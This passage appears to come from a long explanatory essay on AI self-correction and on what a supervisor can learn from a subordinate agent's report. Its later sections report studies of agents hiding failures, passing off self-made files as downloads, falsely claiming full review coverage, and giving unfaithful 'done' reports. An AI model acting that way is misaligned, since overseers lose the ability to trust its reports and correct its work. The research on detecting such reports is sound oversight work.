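Anyone can check a proposed answer to a SAT puzzle using only the question, by putting the values into the conditions and seeing whether each one holds. Finding the values may take a long search, but checking them takes one pass through the conditions. The check also does not depend on how the model found the answer, so a mistake in the search need not carry over into the check. If a condition fails, the answer is wrong, and the model can start the repair from that condition.

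By contrast, a question such as "In what year did this scientist win that award?" contains nothing that rules out a wrong year. If the model never learned the right year, it can only compare its answer with the same faulty memory that produced it.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested whether extra reasoning helps with questions like this. They gave 14 reasoning models three sets of factual questions, without outside sources, and varied how long the models reasoned. Accuracy hardly changed for most of them. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning and scored almost the same. The Gemini 2.5 models did improve, mainly because their shortest setting cut them off before they had finished.

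Longer reasoning often led to more false answers. On one question set, GPT-5 mini's rate of wrong answers rose by over 15 percentage points. Most of the wrong answers from the smaller gpt-oss-20b were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one case it guessed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and then expressed fair confidence in the date, which was wrong. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which a model often gives the same wrong answer with full reasoning as without it.

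Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what thinking can do. The fact influences the model only through training, the model produces the reasoning, and the reasoning produces the answer. Information about the fact can shrink along this chain but cannot grow. Suppose that a question has m equally likely answers and that the trained model holds an amount of information I about the right one. However long it reasons,

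probability of a wrong answer ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

If the model has never seen a particular birthday, then I = 0 and m = 365, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 88%. (The bound is loose, since a pure guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time.) The limit does not constrain a model on a SAT puzzle, because the question contains all the information needed to determine which answers are right, and more computation can extract it.

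Detecting an error does not supply a missing fact. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) found that flagging a false claim barely helped if the model had never learned the true value and the checker did not supply it. Access to information did help in Zhao and colleagues' study. When GPT-5 mini had a search tool, longer reasoning raised its accuracy on a set of hard research questions from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning did not change its accuracy.

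This distinction means that in report-only review, a supervisor can catch errors in some reports from the report alone. If a subordinate returns a timetable, and the task listed the rules the timetable must obey, the supervisor can check it against every rule. The subordinate didn't write the rules, so it can't make a bad timetable pass by describing it well. The supervisor still has to do the checking properly, however. Even on SAT, Mistral Large left a third of the puzzles wrong after revision.

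The claim "Fixed, all tests pass" is more like the birthday. Whether the tests passed depends on what happened on the computer, and a supervisor can't determine that from the task or by thinking longer about the claim.

### Training a model to correct itself

The negative results of 2023 came from prompting models that nobody had trained to correct their own answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to revise its answers to competition maths problems. Before this training, revision lowered the model's accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%.

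Researchers first trained the model to imitate examples of successful correction. This mostly taught it to leave its answers alone, and one version got 55.0% of answers right both before and after trying to correct them. Models trained this way could also learn to fix the mistakes in the examples without getting better at fixing their own, which were different.

The method that worked, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. The first stage rewards a correct second answer while keeping the model's first answers close to what they were before training. This stops the model from perfecting its first answer and repeating it. The second stage rewards correct answers on both attempts, with a bonus when the second improves on the first.

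After SCoRe, the model scored 60.0% at first and 64.4% after revision. The share of problems on which revision made a right answer wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which it fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) separates the ability to keep right answers from the ability to fix wrong ones, and on maths SCoRe mainly improved the first. On programming problems, a SCoRe-trained version of Gemini 1.0 Pro also got better at fixing wrong answers, doing so on 15.2% of problems, up from 7.9%.

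These gains remain in two fair comparisons. Training the same model to give a single good answer raised its first-try accuracy to 61.8%, still below 64.4%, and revision then lowered its accuracy. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over separate attempts gained 7.4 points, while using half of them for revisions gained 10.5.

SCoRe therefore disproves the broad claim that language models cannot correct their own reasoning. It is weaker evidence against the original finding that asking an ordinary model to recheck its work doesn't reliably help. The training also relied on outside evidence, since the rewards came from a program that compared each answer with the known correct one or ran the code against test cases. The trained model can revise its answers without these checks, but it learned when to rely on its answers through many such checks during training.

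Later work also found that self-correction depends partly on when a model leaves an answer unchanged. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) tested several training methods and found that some produced many corrections but lower final accuracy than methods that revised less. Kang and colleagues found that the reasoning models they studied reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, and gained only a few points from reflection.

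Some models trained for reasoning do revise well. In Zhang's tests, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 repaired 48% of its wrong answers on GSM8K and spoiled 4% of its right ones. Its r / s was about 11, well above the 3.9 it needed.

Zhang also left the model unchanged and trained a small separate program to decide whether to revise, based on signs such as the model's confidence in its first answer. On yes-or-no reading questions, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. On questions about cause and correlation, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score from 56.1% to 83.7%, but revising selectively left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory, and they suggest that the signs of a bad first answer differ between models and tasks.

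## Correcting errors with test results, tools and search

A model that revises without outside evidence has to guess which of its answers are wrong. Test results, tool output and search results can replace some of that guessing, but each kind of evidence establishes something narrower than whether the answer is right.

| Signal | What goes in | What comes back | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
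| Running code on tests | A program, some inputs and the expected results | Pass or fail for each test, plus error messages | The program gives the expected results on those inputs |
| Search | A query, usually one the model writes | Text from a web page or document | A source agrees or disagrees with the answer |
| Rule checker | A puzzle and a proposed solution | Accept or reject, sometimes with the broken rule | The solution obeys the rules |
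| Proof checker | A formal statement and a proof | Accept, or an error at the step that fails | The statement follows from the definitions and axioms |

Suppose a model writes a program to recognise leap years, and the program answers "yes" for every year divisible by 4. That is wrong for 1900, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. Tests for 2023, 2024 and 2000 would all pass. The bug affects 3 years in every 400, so ten tests on randomly chosen years would miss it with probability 0.9925^10, or about 93%. Someone who knew the rule would catch it with one test, for 1900.

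Search can introduce errors because pages can be wrong or out of date. For example, a model might correctly name a company's current chief executive, then find a three-year-old article that names the previous one and change its answer to match.

### The first experiments with tools

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) gave models a tool for each type of task: Google search for factual questions, a Python interpreter for maths problems, and the Perspective service, which scores text for toxicity. The model wrote a first answer, critiqued it with the tool's help, and then revised it, for up to three or four rounds. In the main version, the model received no oracle labels. The researchers also had the model write critiques without the tools. The table gives ChatGPT's percentage of correct answers.

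| Question set | First answer | Revised with the tool | Revised without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (facts) | 51.8 | 62.0 | 55.2 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 72.9 | 75.1 | 73.5 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | 32.7 | 40.3 | 33.1 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 72.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 82.0 | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| TabMWP (maths with tables) | 75.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 |

Most of the gain on the factual questions disappeared without search, but most of the gain on GSM8K and TabMWP remained without outside feedback. Gou and colleagues conclude that outside feedback is crucial, but their results support this much better for factual questions than for maths problems.

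A likely reason is that the interpreter returned only an error message or a number, with no indication of whether the number was right. A program that computes $18 for Christina's gift bags, where the right answer is $24, runs without an error. The interpreter made more difference to an older model, text-davinci-003, whose GSM8K score rose from 70.1% to 72.2% with the tool and fell to 68.3% without it.

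Search could also reduce accuracy. Gou and colleagues tested ReAct, a method in which the model searches while it works out its first answer. ChatGPT scored 63.7% on TriviaQA with ReAct, compared with 72.9% when it reasoned from memory. The search tool returned at most 400 characters from the top result, so a poor extract may sometimes have led ChatGPT to answer wrongly when it could have answered correctly from memory. The researchers also stored every search result to keep their experiments repeatable, because Google's results change over time. A working system that did the same would soon be checking answers against outdated pages.

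The chance that ChatGPT produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts fell from 19.2% to 4.0% when it corrected itself using feedback from Perspective, a tool that scores toxicity, and rose to 22.3% when it corrected itself without the tool. However, Perspective also supplied the final score, so the experiment shows that ChatGPT could lower that score but doesn't show that people would find the text less offensive.

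Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, studied code repair with and without running the tests. One task, TransCoder, was to translate 560 functions from C++ to Python, with ten tests for each. Another was to solve the MBPP set of Python problems, with three tests for each. The researchers tried several feedback formats, and the table shows the best result from each condition.

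| Model and task | First program | Revised without running tests | Revised with test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, TransCoder | 80.4 | 83.9 | 92.5 |
| GPT-3.5, TransCoder | 89.1 | 89.1 | 92.7 |
| GPT-4, TransCoder | 77.3 | 78.4 | 90.4 |
| Codex, MBPP | 61.4 | 66.2 | 70.8 |
| GPT-3.5, MBPP | 67.6 | 69.2 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4, MBPP | 72.8 | 76.4 | 80.6 |

Test results helped every model on both tasks. On TransCoder, Codex got about three-quarters of its gain from a bare statement that its program had failed. GPT-4 benefited more from details, reaching 80.9% with the bare statement and 88.8% when the feedback showed which tests had failed and how.

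The MBPP gains are better evidence than the TransCoder gains that the code improved. On TransCoder, the model could see all ten tests used for its final score, so a program that stored the ten expected answers would have passed. On MBPP, the model saw one test and the researchers hid the other two.

In a third task, which had no tests, the models wrote database queries, ran them, and saw the first rows of the result. With this help, Codex improved from 81.3% to 84.1%, but GPT-4 improved only from 73.2% to 73.6%. Seeing a program's output is of limited use to a model that doesn't know what the output should be.

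### Repairing a program or writing a new one

Repairing a program takes extra model calls, which could instead be used to write new programs and run the same tests on them. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared the two strategies, using equal numbers of programs, in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* For repair, they ran each program on the tests, gave the model the error message, and had it explain the failure and write a fix.

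Whether repair helped depended on how the budget was split between writing new programs and repairing them. On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of coding challenges, GPT-4 solved 1.05 times as many problems when it wrote ten different programs and repaired each one once as when it wrote 20 fresh programs. When it wrote only two programs and repaired each ten times, it solved 0.97 times as many as with 22 fresh ones. A varied set of first attempts helped more than repeated repairs of a few, since a set of ten programs is more likely than a set of two to include one that is close to correct.

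The weak point was the explanation step. A failed test shows that the program is wrong but often gives little idea why. When a stronger model wrote the explanations for a weaker one, the weaker model's repairs beat both its own self-repair and fresh sampling. In another experiment, 16 human programmers explained 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% with the human ones. On the hardest problems, the rate rose from 3.7% to 14.7%.

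GPT-4's explanations were clearly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers. The programmers also expressed doubt in seven of their explanations, while GPT-4 never did. Kamoi and colleagues describe this feedback bottleneck, and it persists here even though tests have shown that the program fails. A supervisor that runs the tests and forwards the error message has detected the failure, but the subordinate still has to find the cause.

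### The same model with two different checkers

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, kept the same model, GPT-4, as the source of answers and changed only the checker. They used 100 puzzles of each of four kinds:

- In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24.
- In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match.
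- In Blocksworld, the player plans a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same game with unrelated words in place of the usual ones, so that an action might be called "succumb".

These puzzles have so many possible answers that a model can't succeed by elimination, as it could on five-option questions. But a short program can check any proposed answer with certainty. For a colouring, it compares the colours at the two ends of each link.

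In the first arrangement, GPT-4 proposed an answer and then judged it in a separate query. The loop ended when GPT-4 approved an answer or ran out of rounds. In the second, the checking program judged the answer, and GPT-4 received a bare rejection, the first error, or a list of every error. In the third, GPT-4 got no feedback and answered the same question repeatedly until the program accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, with a majority vote over 15 answers for comparison.

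| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks its own answers | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Program checks, bare rejection | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Program checks, reports first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Program checks, reports every error | not tested | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Program checks 15 fresh attempts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
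| Program checks 25 fresh attempts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Majority vote over 15 attempts | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

GPT-4's own checking lowered the score on three of the four puzzles. Two of those drops are small enough to be chance, but the drop on graph colouring, from 16 to 2, is too large for that. In a separate test of its judgement, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings, so it usually threw away a right answer and kept going until it ran out of rounds. It was much better at spotting bad colourings, wrongly accepting 25 of 382.

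Overall accuracy can hide this problem. GPT-4 rejected 100 of the 103 valid Mystery Blocksworld plans, but it still judged 79.6% of all the plans in the test correctly because most of them were invalid.

Its written critiques were unreliable too. On graph colouring, it cited links that did not exist. In the Game of 24, it sometimes correctly calculated that an expression equalled 24 but still marked it as wrong.

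The checking program never rejects a valid answer, so s, the share of right answers that revision spoils, is zero. The earlier formula for the change in accuracy therefore becomes (1 − p) × r, which cannot be negative. Although the program also decided the final score, it differs from an oracle label because it needs only the puzzle, so a working system could use it on a puzzle that nobody has solved.

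Except on Blocksworld, the content of the feedback made little difference: GPT-4 did about as well when it started over on each attempt as when it could read about its earlier mistakes. Majority voting over the same number of attempts gave almost no improvement, so the gain came from using a program that could recognize a correct answer.

A checker cannot make one appear, however. If a model solves a puzzle with probability q on each independent attempt, then

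probability of success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If q were 16% for every colouring puzzle, 15 attempts would solve about 93% of them. GPT-4 solved 40%, presumably because it had almost no chance on many of the puzzles, however often it tried.

Blocksworld is the exception to most of this. GPT-4's own checking raised its score from 40 to 55, and feedback on its first error raised it to 87, well above the 72 it reached with 25 fresh attempts. GPT-4 therefore made good use of criticism on Blocksworld, although Stechly and colleagues conclude that models are mainly useful for generating ideas. It did not do so on Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules under different names, so it may have been relying on familiar wording.

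These results come from an early version of GPT-4, and newer models are much better at checking answers against explicit rules, as Stav and colleagues found with SAT puzzles. Where a checking program exists, it still uses less compute and is more reliable. A supervisor with such a program can ask for many attempts and keep one that passes, without explaining what was wrong with the others.

### Coding agents and their tests

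Coding agents now routinely work in test loops. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that edit code, run it, read the test failures and runtime errors, and edit again. Many also use static analysis, in which a program checks code for faults without running it. The software around the model that makes this possible is called a harness.

Fu and colleagues separate the parts of a harness that the system provides, such as isolated environments and validators, from the code that an agent creates as it works. That code includes regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. The distinction affects how much a supervisor can rely on a passing test, because a test that the subordinate wrote is not independent evidence.

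The leap-year program shows how a self-written test can mislead. A model that believes every fourth year is a leap year will write a test that expects 1900 to be one. Its own program will pass this test, and a correct program would fail it. The output comes from actually running the test, but the program and the test contain the same misunderstanding. This may also explain why some wrong programs in Reflexion passed the model's own tests.

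Self-written tests are hard to avoid in practice. Olausson and colleagues point out that the problems they used came with complete sets of tests, while real software often has an incomplete specification and lacks tests for individual pieces of code. When an agent adds a new feature, the existing tests usually cover only the old behaviour. The agent can use them to check that it hasn't broken anything, but it has to write new ones to check the feature.

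Fu and colleagues list among the field's open problems whether such checks are adequate and how to verify what code means when running it is not enough to tell. For example, tests can establish that a function returns a list in alphabetical order, but not that the customer wanted alphabetical order.

### Proofs checked by computer

A proof checker can confirm that a claim holds in every case, while tests cover only the inputs someone tried. Lean, the best-known proof checker, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check step by step. A model can write a proof, read Lean's error messages and try again, much as it would with tests. A proof about the leap-year program, for example, could cover every year.

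AI systems now use Lean on major research problems. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. VP ≠ VNP means that some polynomials cannot be computed efficiently using only addition and multiplication. The paper is 70 pages long, and the Lean version is about 73,000 lines (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*). OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours later, with 440,000 lines of Lean, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

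Mathematicians have started to treat a Lean check itself as evidence that a proof is correct. Henry Yuen, who proved a weaker version of a theorem about quantum games in 2016, writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumes OpenAI's proof of the stronger version is right. He had not yet digested the argument, but he knew there was supposed to be a Lean version. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes researchers who use Lean to claim a theorem before writing it up, and one who held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

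Lean verifies that the formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms, but it can't check whether that statement matches what the author describes in words. As 凤凰网 explains, a premise may be missing or a definition may have changed, and a person has to read the formal statement to find out.

VP ≠ VNP shows why this reading takes care. The usual example of a hard polynomial is the permanent, which is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. The determinant is easy to compute. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent is easy too. A theorem that covers every number system therefore has to use a different polynomial in those systems.

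Lean also lets an author add axioms, which it accepts without proof. Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean*, a Lean package, offers a "machine-verified" proof that P ≠ NP, but the proof relies on two added axioms, which the package's description calls classical results. *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP* (Arthanari, 2026) announces the opposite conclusion. They can't both be right, and whether P equals NP is still an open problem in computer science, so the label "machine-verified" is little evidence that a claim has been proved.

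If a subordinate reports that Lean accepted its proof, the supervisor can run Lean on the files and then read the main statement, the definitions it depends on and the list of axioms. That is much less work than reading the whole proof.

### When models don't use correct feedback

Outside feedback usually helps, and it helps weaker models most. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised flawed responses with or without a user's comment on them. On a set of naturally occurring examples, the comment raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model, and from 26% to 53% for a small one, which still left nearly half the problems unfixed.

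Vague or mistaken feedback could explain some of these failures. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out by giving models the best feedback they could produce. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake without giving away the answer. The feedback model could see the right answer and, for some question sets, a worked solution. The model being tested then tried again, up to ten times. Only wrong answers went back for revision, so accuracy could not fall.

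Every model still levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the sound feedback. Even the best models stayed 15–25% short of that level on AIME competition problems and 3–8% short on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. o4-mini classified Claude 3.7's remaining errors on four question sets, and human checkers agreed with 96% of a sample of its classifications. In 62.8% to 100% of these errors, depending on the question set, Claude 3.7 had received clear and accurate feedback but failed to use it. Most of the others came from flawed feedback, which GPT-4.1 mini sometimes wrote even though it had been given the correct answer.

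The strangest results came from multiple-choice questions, where models often kept returning to the same one or two options after being told they were wrong. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would reach the right one by its fourth attempt. Llama 4 Maverick ended at 85.9% when told only that its answers were wrong, and at 96.5% when given full explanations. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found that discarding rejected answers helped, though it did not close the gap. They could not explain the models' resistance to feedback by the model's confidence, the difficulty of the problem or how familiar the topic was.

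In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a program to write the feedback so that it would not be flawed. Their tasks had rules that a program can check, such as an exact length and certain phrases that the text must include. After each draft, the program reported every rule that the text still broke. If the text was too long, for instance, the report gave the exact number of words to cut. The researchers tested 19 models on three types of task, with 480 tasks of each type and up to eight revisions.

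Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. The strongest models can therefore almost always act on exact feedback about simple rules. Competition maths is harder, and *Feedback Friction* used models from early 2025, so it is unclear how much of the resistance to feedback it found remains in current models. Among the smaller models, size was a poor predictor of success. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 75.8% of the time, while Qwen3 32B, which is four times as large, succeeded 56.0% of the time.

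Models that failed tended to repeat themselves. On the exact-length tasks, 84.8% of failed runs contained a draft identical to an earlier one, and runs with more repetition were less likely to recover later. In a selection of runs where Llama 3.1 8B was stuck, deleting the earlier conversation while keeping the current draft and its feedback made the model 42.2 percentage points more likely to produce something new on its next attempt, but only 10.8 points more likely to succeed in the end.

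Giving the draft to another model could work much better than returning it to the model that wrote it. Given the same drafts by Qwen3 14B and the same kind of feedback, Qwen3 14B finished the task 15.8% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B finished it 84.6% of the time. After sending an accurate correction, a supervisor still needs to check the next draft. If the draft comes back unchanged, giving the work to a different subordinate may work better than repeating the correction.

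## What a supervisor can learn from a subordinate's report

The more often subordinates send the same report after bad work as after good work, the less a supervisor learns from it. Researchers have compared reports with what happened in tasks they had sabotaged, in ordinary tasks and in real software projects.

### How reports depart from events

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave agents built on 11 models 200 tasks that the agents could not complete as asked, because of a broken tool, a missing file or a similar obstacle. They took the term "upward deception" from research on employees who hide bad news from their managers. To define it, they judge the task twice, once from the final report R and once from the trajectory τ, scoring 1 for success and 0 for failure. With g for the user's goal, upward deception occurs when

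Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

With only two possible scores, this means the task looks successful in the report but unsuccessful in the trajectory. The definition does not require intent to mislead. The table gives the percentage of runs in which agents concealed the obstacle.

| Obstacle | What counted as concealing it | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | Answering without admitting this | 62.5 | 27.5 (GPT-4.1) | 97.5 (Kimi K2) |
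| The file lacks the information needed | Answering without admitting this | 76.4 | 55.0 (Llama 3.1) | 90.0 (Kimi K2) |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is readable | Using the other file without disclosing it | 53.6 | 2.5 (Llama 3.1) | 90.0 (GLM-4.5) |
| There is no download tool | Not admitting that the download failed | 72.1 | 30.0 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5 (two models) |
| The file to download does not exist | Not admitting that the download failed | 60.7 | 0 (GPT-5) | 82.5 (DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) |

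When the file did not exist, agents wrote it themselves and passed it off as the download in 45% of runs on average. GPT-5 often wrote a substitute too, but it labelled the file as synthetic, which counted as honest.

Every task had an obstacle built in, so these rates measure how often an agent conceals a failure once it has happened, not how often reports are false in ordinary work. A supervisor needs to know the rate of concealment to weigh a report of success.

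The rates also depended on the instructions. Many of the reading tasks required a fixed answer format, such as multiple choice. Without that requirement, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus concealed the obstacle in 47.5% of runs instead of 87.5%. Telling three of the models not to guess and to report any problems cut concealment by 33 to 48 percentage points. In the 2026 version of the study, Guo and colleagues gave agents a tool for reporting failure. Concealment of a broken reading tool fell from 92.5% to 25.0%, but undisclosed use of the wrong file fell only from 52.5% to 45.0%. A supervisor that asks for reports in a fixed format should therefore include a place to report failure.

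Agents also misreport work that they could have finished. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) asked 12 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files and report what they had covered. Each set fit in the model's working memory. A file counted as reviewed if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else, yet agents missed at least one file entirely in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

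Of these incomplete reviews, 409 (52.8%) came with a false claim of full coverage, and another 27.5% did not mention the gap. Only 366 reviews covered every file, so even if all of them came with a claim of full coverage, only 47% of such claims were true.

Agents that made the false claims also reviewed less well, missing 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that covered every file. In another experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to use subagents. Coverage improved, but between 83% and 100% of each model's incomplete reviews were still misleading.

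*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from developers' sessions on public software projects. In 162 of them (37%), the agent's own records contradicted or failed to support at least one claim. The researchers also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, and 69% of these overstated what the work had achieved.

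Independent evidence helps a supervisor only if it bears on the claim being checked. Many of the false claims accompanied real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the changes to the wrong copy of the project. A supervisor that reran the tests would have seen them all pass, because the tests did not check where the changes had gone.

Lei and Lei (2026) had a similar result in a much smaller study, *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*. They re-checked ten code fixes that a coordinating agent had announced as passed on AITRAP, a live platform with 19 agents. They looked for the described code in the file each announcement named and confirmed six of the fixes. For two others, the code was in a different file, and for a third, it was in a file of the same name in another directory. The last claim failed on a criterion that Lei and Lei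 had not documented.

Matching code existed somewhere for all ten claims, so the study is better evidence that reports give the wrong location for a fix than that they invent fixes. Ten claims is also a very small sample. Lei and Lei operate the coordinating agent and did the checking themselves. They searched the code without running it, so they don't know whether the fixes work.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial of agents with their own email accounts and computers. The agents sometimes reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not. For example, they reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible.

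### What reports leave out

A report can be true and still omit what a supervisor needs to know. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured such omissions by asking a language model 4,799 questions about what had happened during 37 coding tasks. The model answered 92.7% correctly when it had the full record, but 52.0% when it had only the agent's reports.

The gap was nearly as large after successful work. For 30 repairs that passed hidden tests, it was 34.8 points at the end of the task. In one case, an agent working on Django, a toolkit for building websites, noticed that some users might get a server error after changing their password, but its reports did not convey this risk.

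Much of the missing information was detail about things the reports did mention. Two people who examined a sample estimated that these missing details made up 55% to 59% of the gap. For instance, one report mentioned a test but didn't identify the two scripts involved or explain what each did. Adding the supporting details helped, but adding more brief mentions did not.

The 52% figure probably makes the reports look worse than they are, because a model wrote the questions from the full record and some concern minor details. But the gap was about 36 points even on the questions that two models both judged relevant to supervision, though one of the two had written the questions.

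### How much "done" is worth

Suppose subordinates complete 1,000 tasks and get 80% of them right. They report "done" for all of the correct work and for 90% of the incorrect work. The supervisor receives 980 reports of "done", of which 800 are true, so a report of "done" raises the chance that the work is right only from 80% to 81.6%.

The supervisor could now run a test that passes 95% of correct work and 20% of incorrect work, run a much weaker test that passes 95% of both, or ask a second manager to read the same report. The table shows what the supervisor would learn from each.

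| What the supervisor knows | Right | Wrong | Chance that the work is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 800 | 200 | 80.0% |
| The subordinate reported "done" | 800 | 180 | 81.6% |
| "Done", and the work passed the good test | 760 | 36 | 95.5% |
| "Done", and the work passed the weak test | 760 | 171 | 81.6% |
| "Done", and a second manager with no further knowledge accepted the report | 800 | 180 | 81.6% |

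The calculation is easier to follow with odds, meaning the number of right results for each wrong one:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if right) / P(evidence if wrong)

The odds that the work is good start at 4 to 1. A report of "done" multiplies them by 1/0.9, or 1.11, and passing the good test multiplies them by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. That gives odds of 21.1 to 1, or a probability of 95.5%. The weak test's high pass rate can look reassuring, but it passes 95% of both good and bad work, so a pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95, or 1, and leaves them unchanged.

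The good test also gives the supervisor a way to choose which work to reject. A supervisor that sends back whatever fails catches 144 of the 180 wrong results reported as "done", but also sends back 40 right ones. Without a test, all 980 reports look the same, so the supervisor can only accept them all and miss every error, or reject some at random.

Multiplying the two factors assumes that the test doesn't share the subordinate's mistakes. A test that the subordinate wrote may share them, in which case it is closer to the weak test even if it seems good.

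In this example, "done" tells the supervisor little, mostly because subordinates report 90% of their wrong work as done. If they reported only 36% of it as done, the same report would raise the chance that the work is correct from 80% to 91.7%. At 3%, it would raise the chance to 99.3%.

Both of these lower rates come from *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), a study of 9,876 runs of simulated customer service by agents from eight model families. The final state of a database showed whether each run had succeeded, and 8,146 (82.5%) had. In 36% of the failed runs, the agent told the customer that it had done what was asked. The rate was 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Advani treats independent checking as only a possible cause of the difference, because no other domain allowed it.

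If every successful run ended with a claim of success, then 93.0% of such claims were true. A supervisor relying on these claims would have done better than one that knew only the overall success rate, but it would still have accepted 616 failures. The share of failures presented as successes ranged from 13% to 79% across model families, so a supervisor can't assume that claims of success from different subordinates are equally reliable.

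An admission of failure is much stronger evidence than a report of "done". In the 1,000-task example, the 20 reports that are not "done" all concern wrong work, so a supervisor can reject that work with certainty. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, found a similar pattern. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion.

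More honest subordinates would therefore make report-only review work better, but even an honest agent can send a false report if it doesn't know that its work failed. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent added code to create some missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, but the agent found this out only after the user hit the same error again.

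### Why another reader adds no information

The second manager in the example illustrates a general result called the data-processing inequality. It uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much learning B reduces uncertainty about A. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies the inequality to messages between agents. For a supervisor, let Y be whether the work is right, C everything the subordinate has seen, M its report, and V the supervisor's verdict. If the supervisor has only the report to go on, then

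I(Y; V) ≤ I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

This is because anyone who has the earlier item can produce the later one. A subordinate with the full record could write the report, apply the supervisor's rule to it and reach the same verdict. So if the subordinate makes the best use of the record, it can always judge the work at least as well as the supervisor. Likewise, a second manager can learn nothing from the report that an ideal first reader couldn't.

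In the 1,000-task example, the supervisor starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether a piece of work is right. The report removes 0.05 bits on average. The report and the good test together remove 0.37 bits.

The same limit applies when agents discuss a problem. According to *The Reasoning Trap* (2026), if each round of a debate depends only on the previous round, the agents can't gain information about the evidence unless they retrieve something from outside. So when ten managers discuss one report and all approve it, their approvals are not ten separate pieces of evidence in its favour.

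A second reader may still be useful in practice, because the inequality is about how much information is available, and a real model may use only part of it. *PACE* (2026) points out that a model with limited computing power can improve by working longer on the same information, and that exchanging messages is one way to do that work. A second manager might notice a contradiction that the first one missed. *PACE* leaves open, as a question for experiments, whether discussion uses the extra computation better than taking more samples does. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, a majority vote beat debate.

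### When a report is enough

A supervisor also has knowledge of its own, which it did not get from the report. Calling that knowledge K, the limit becomes

I(Y; V) ≤ I(Y; M, K)

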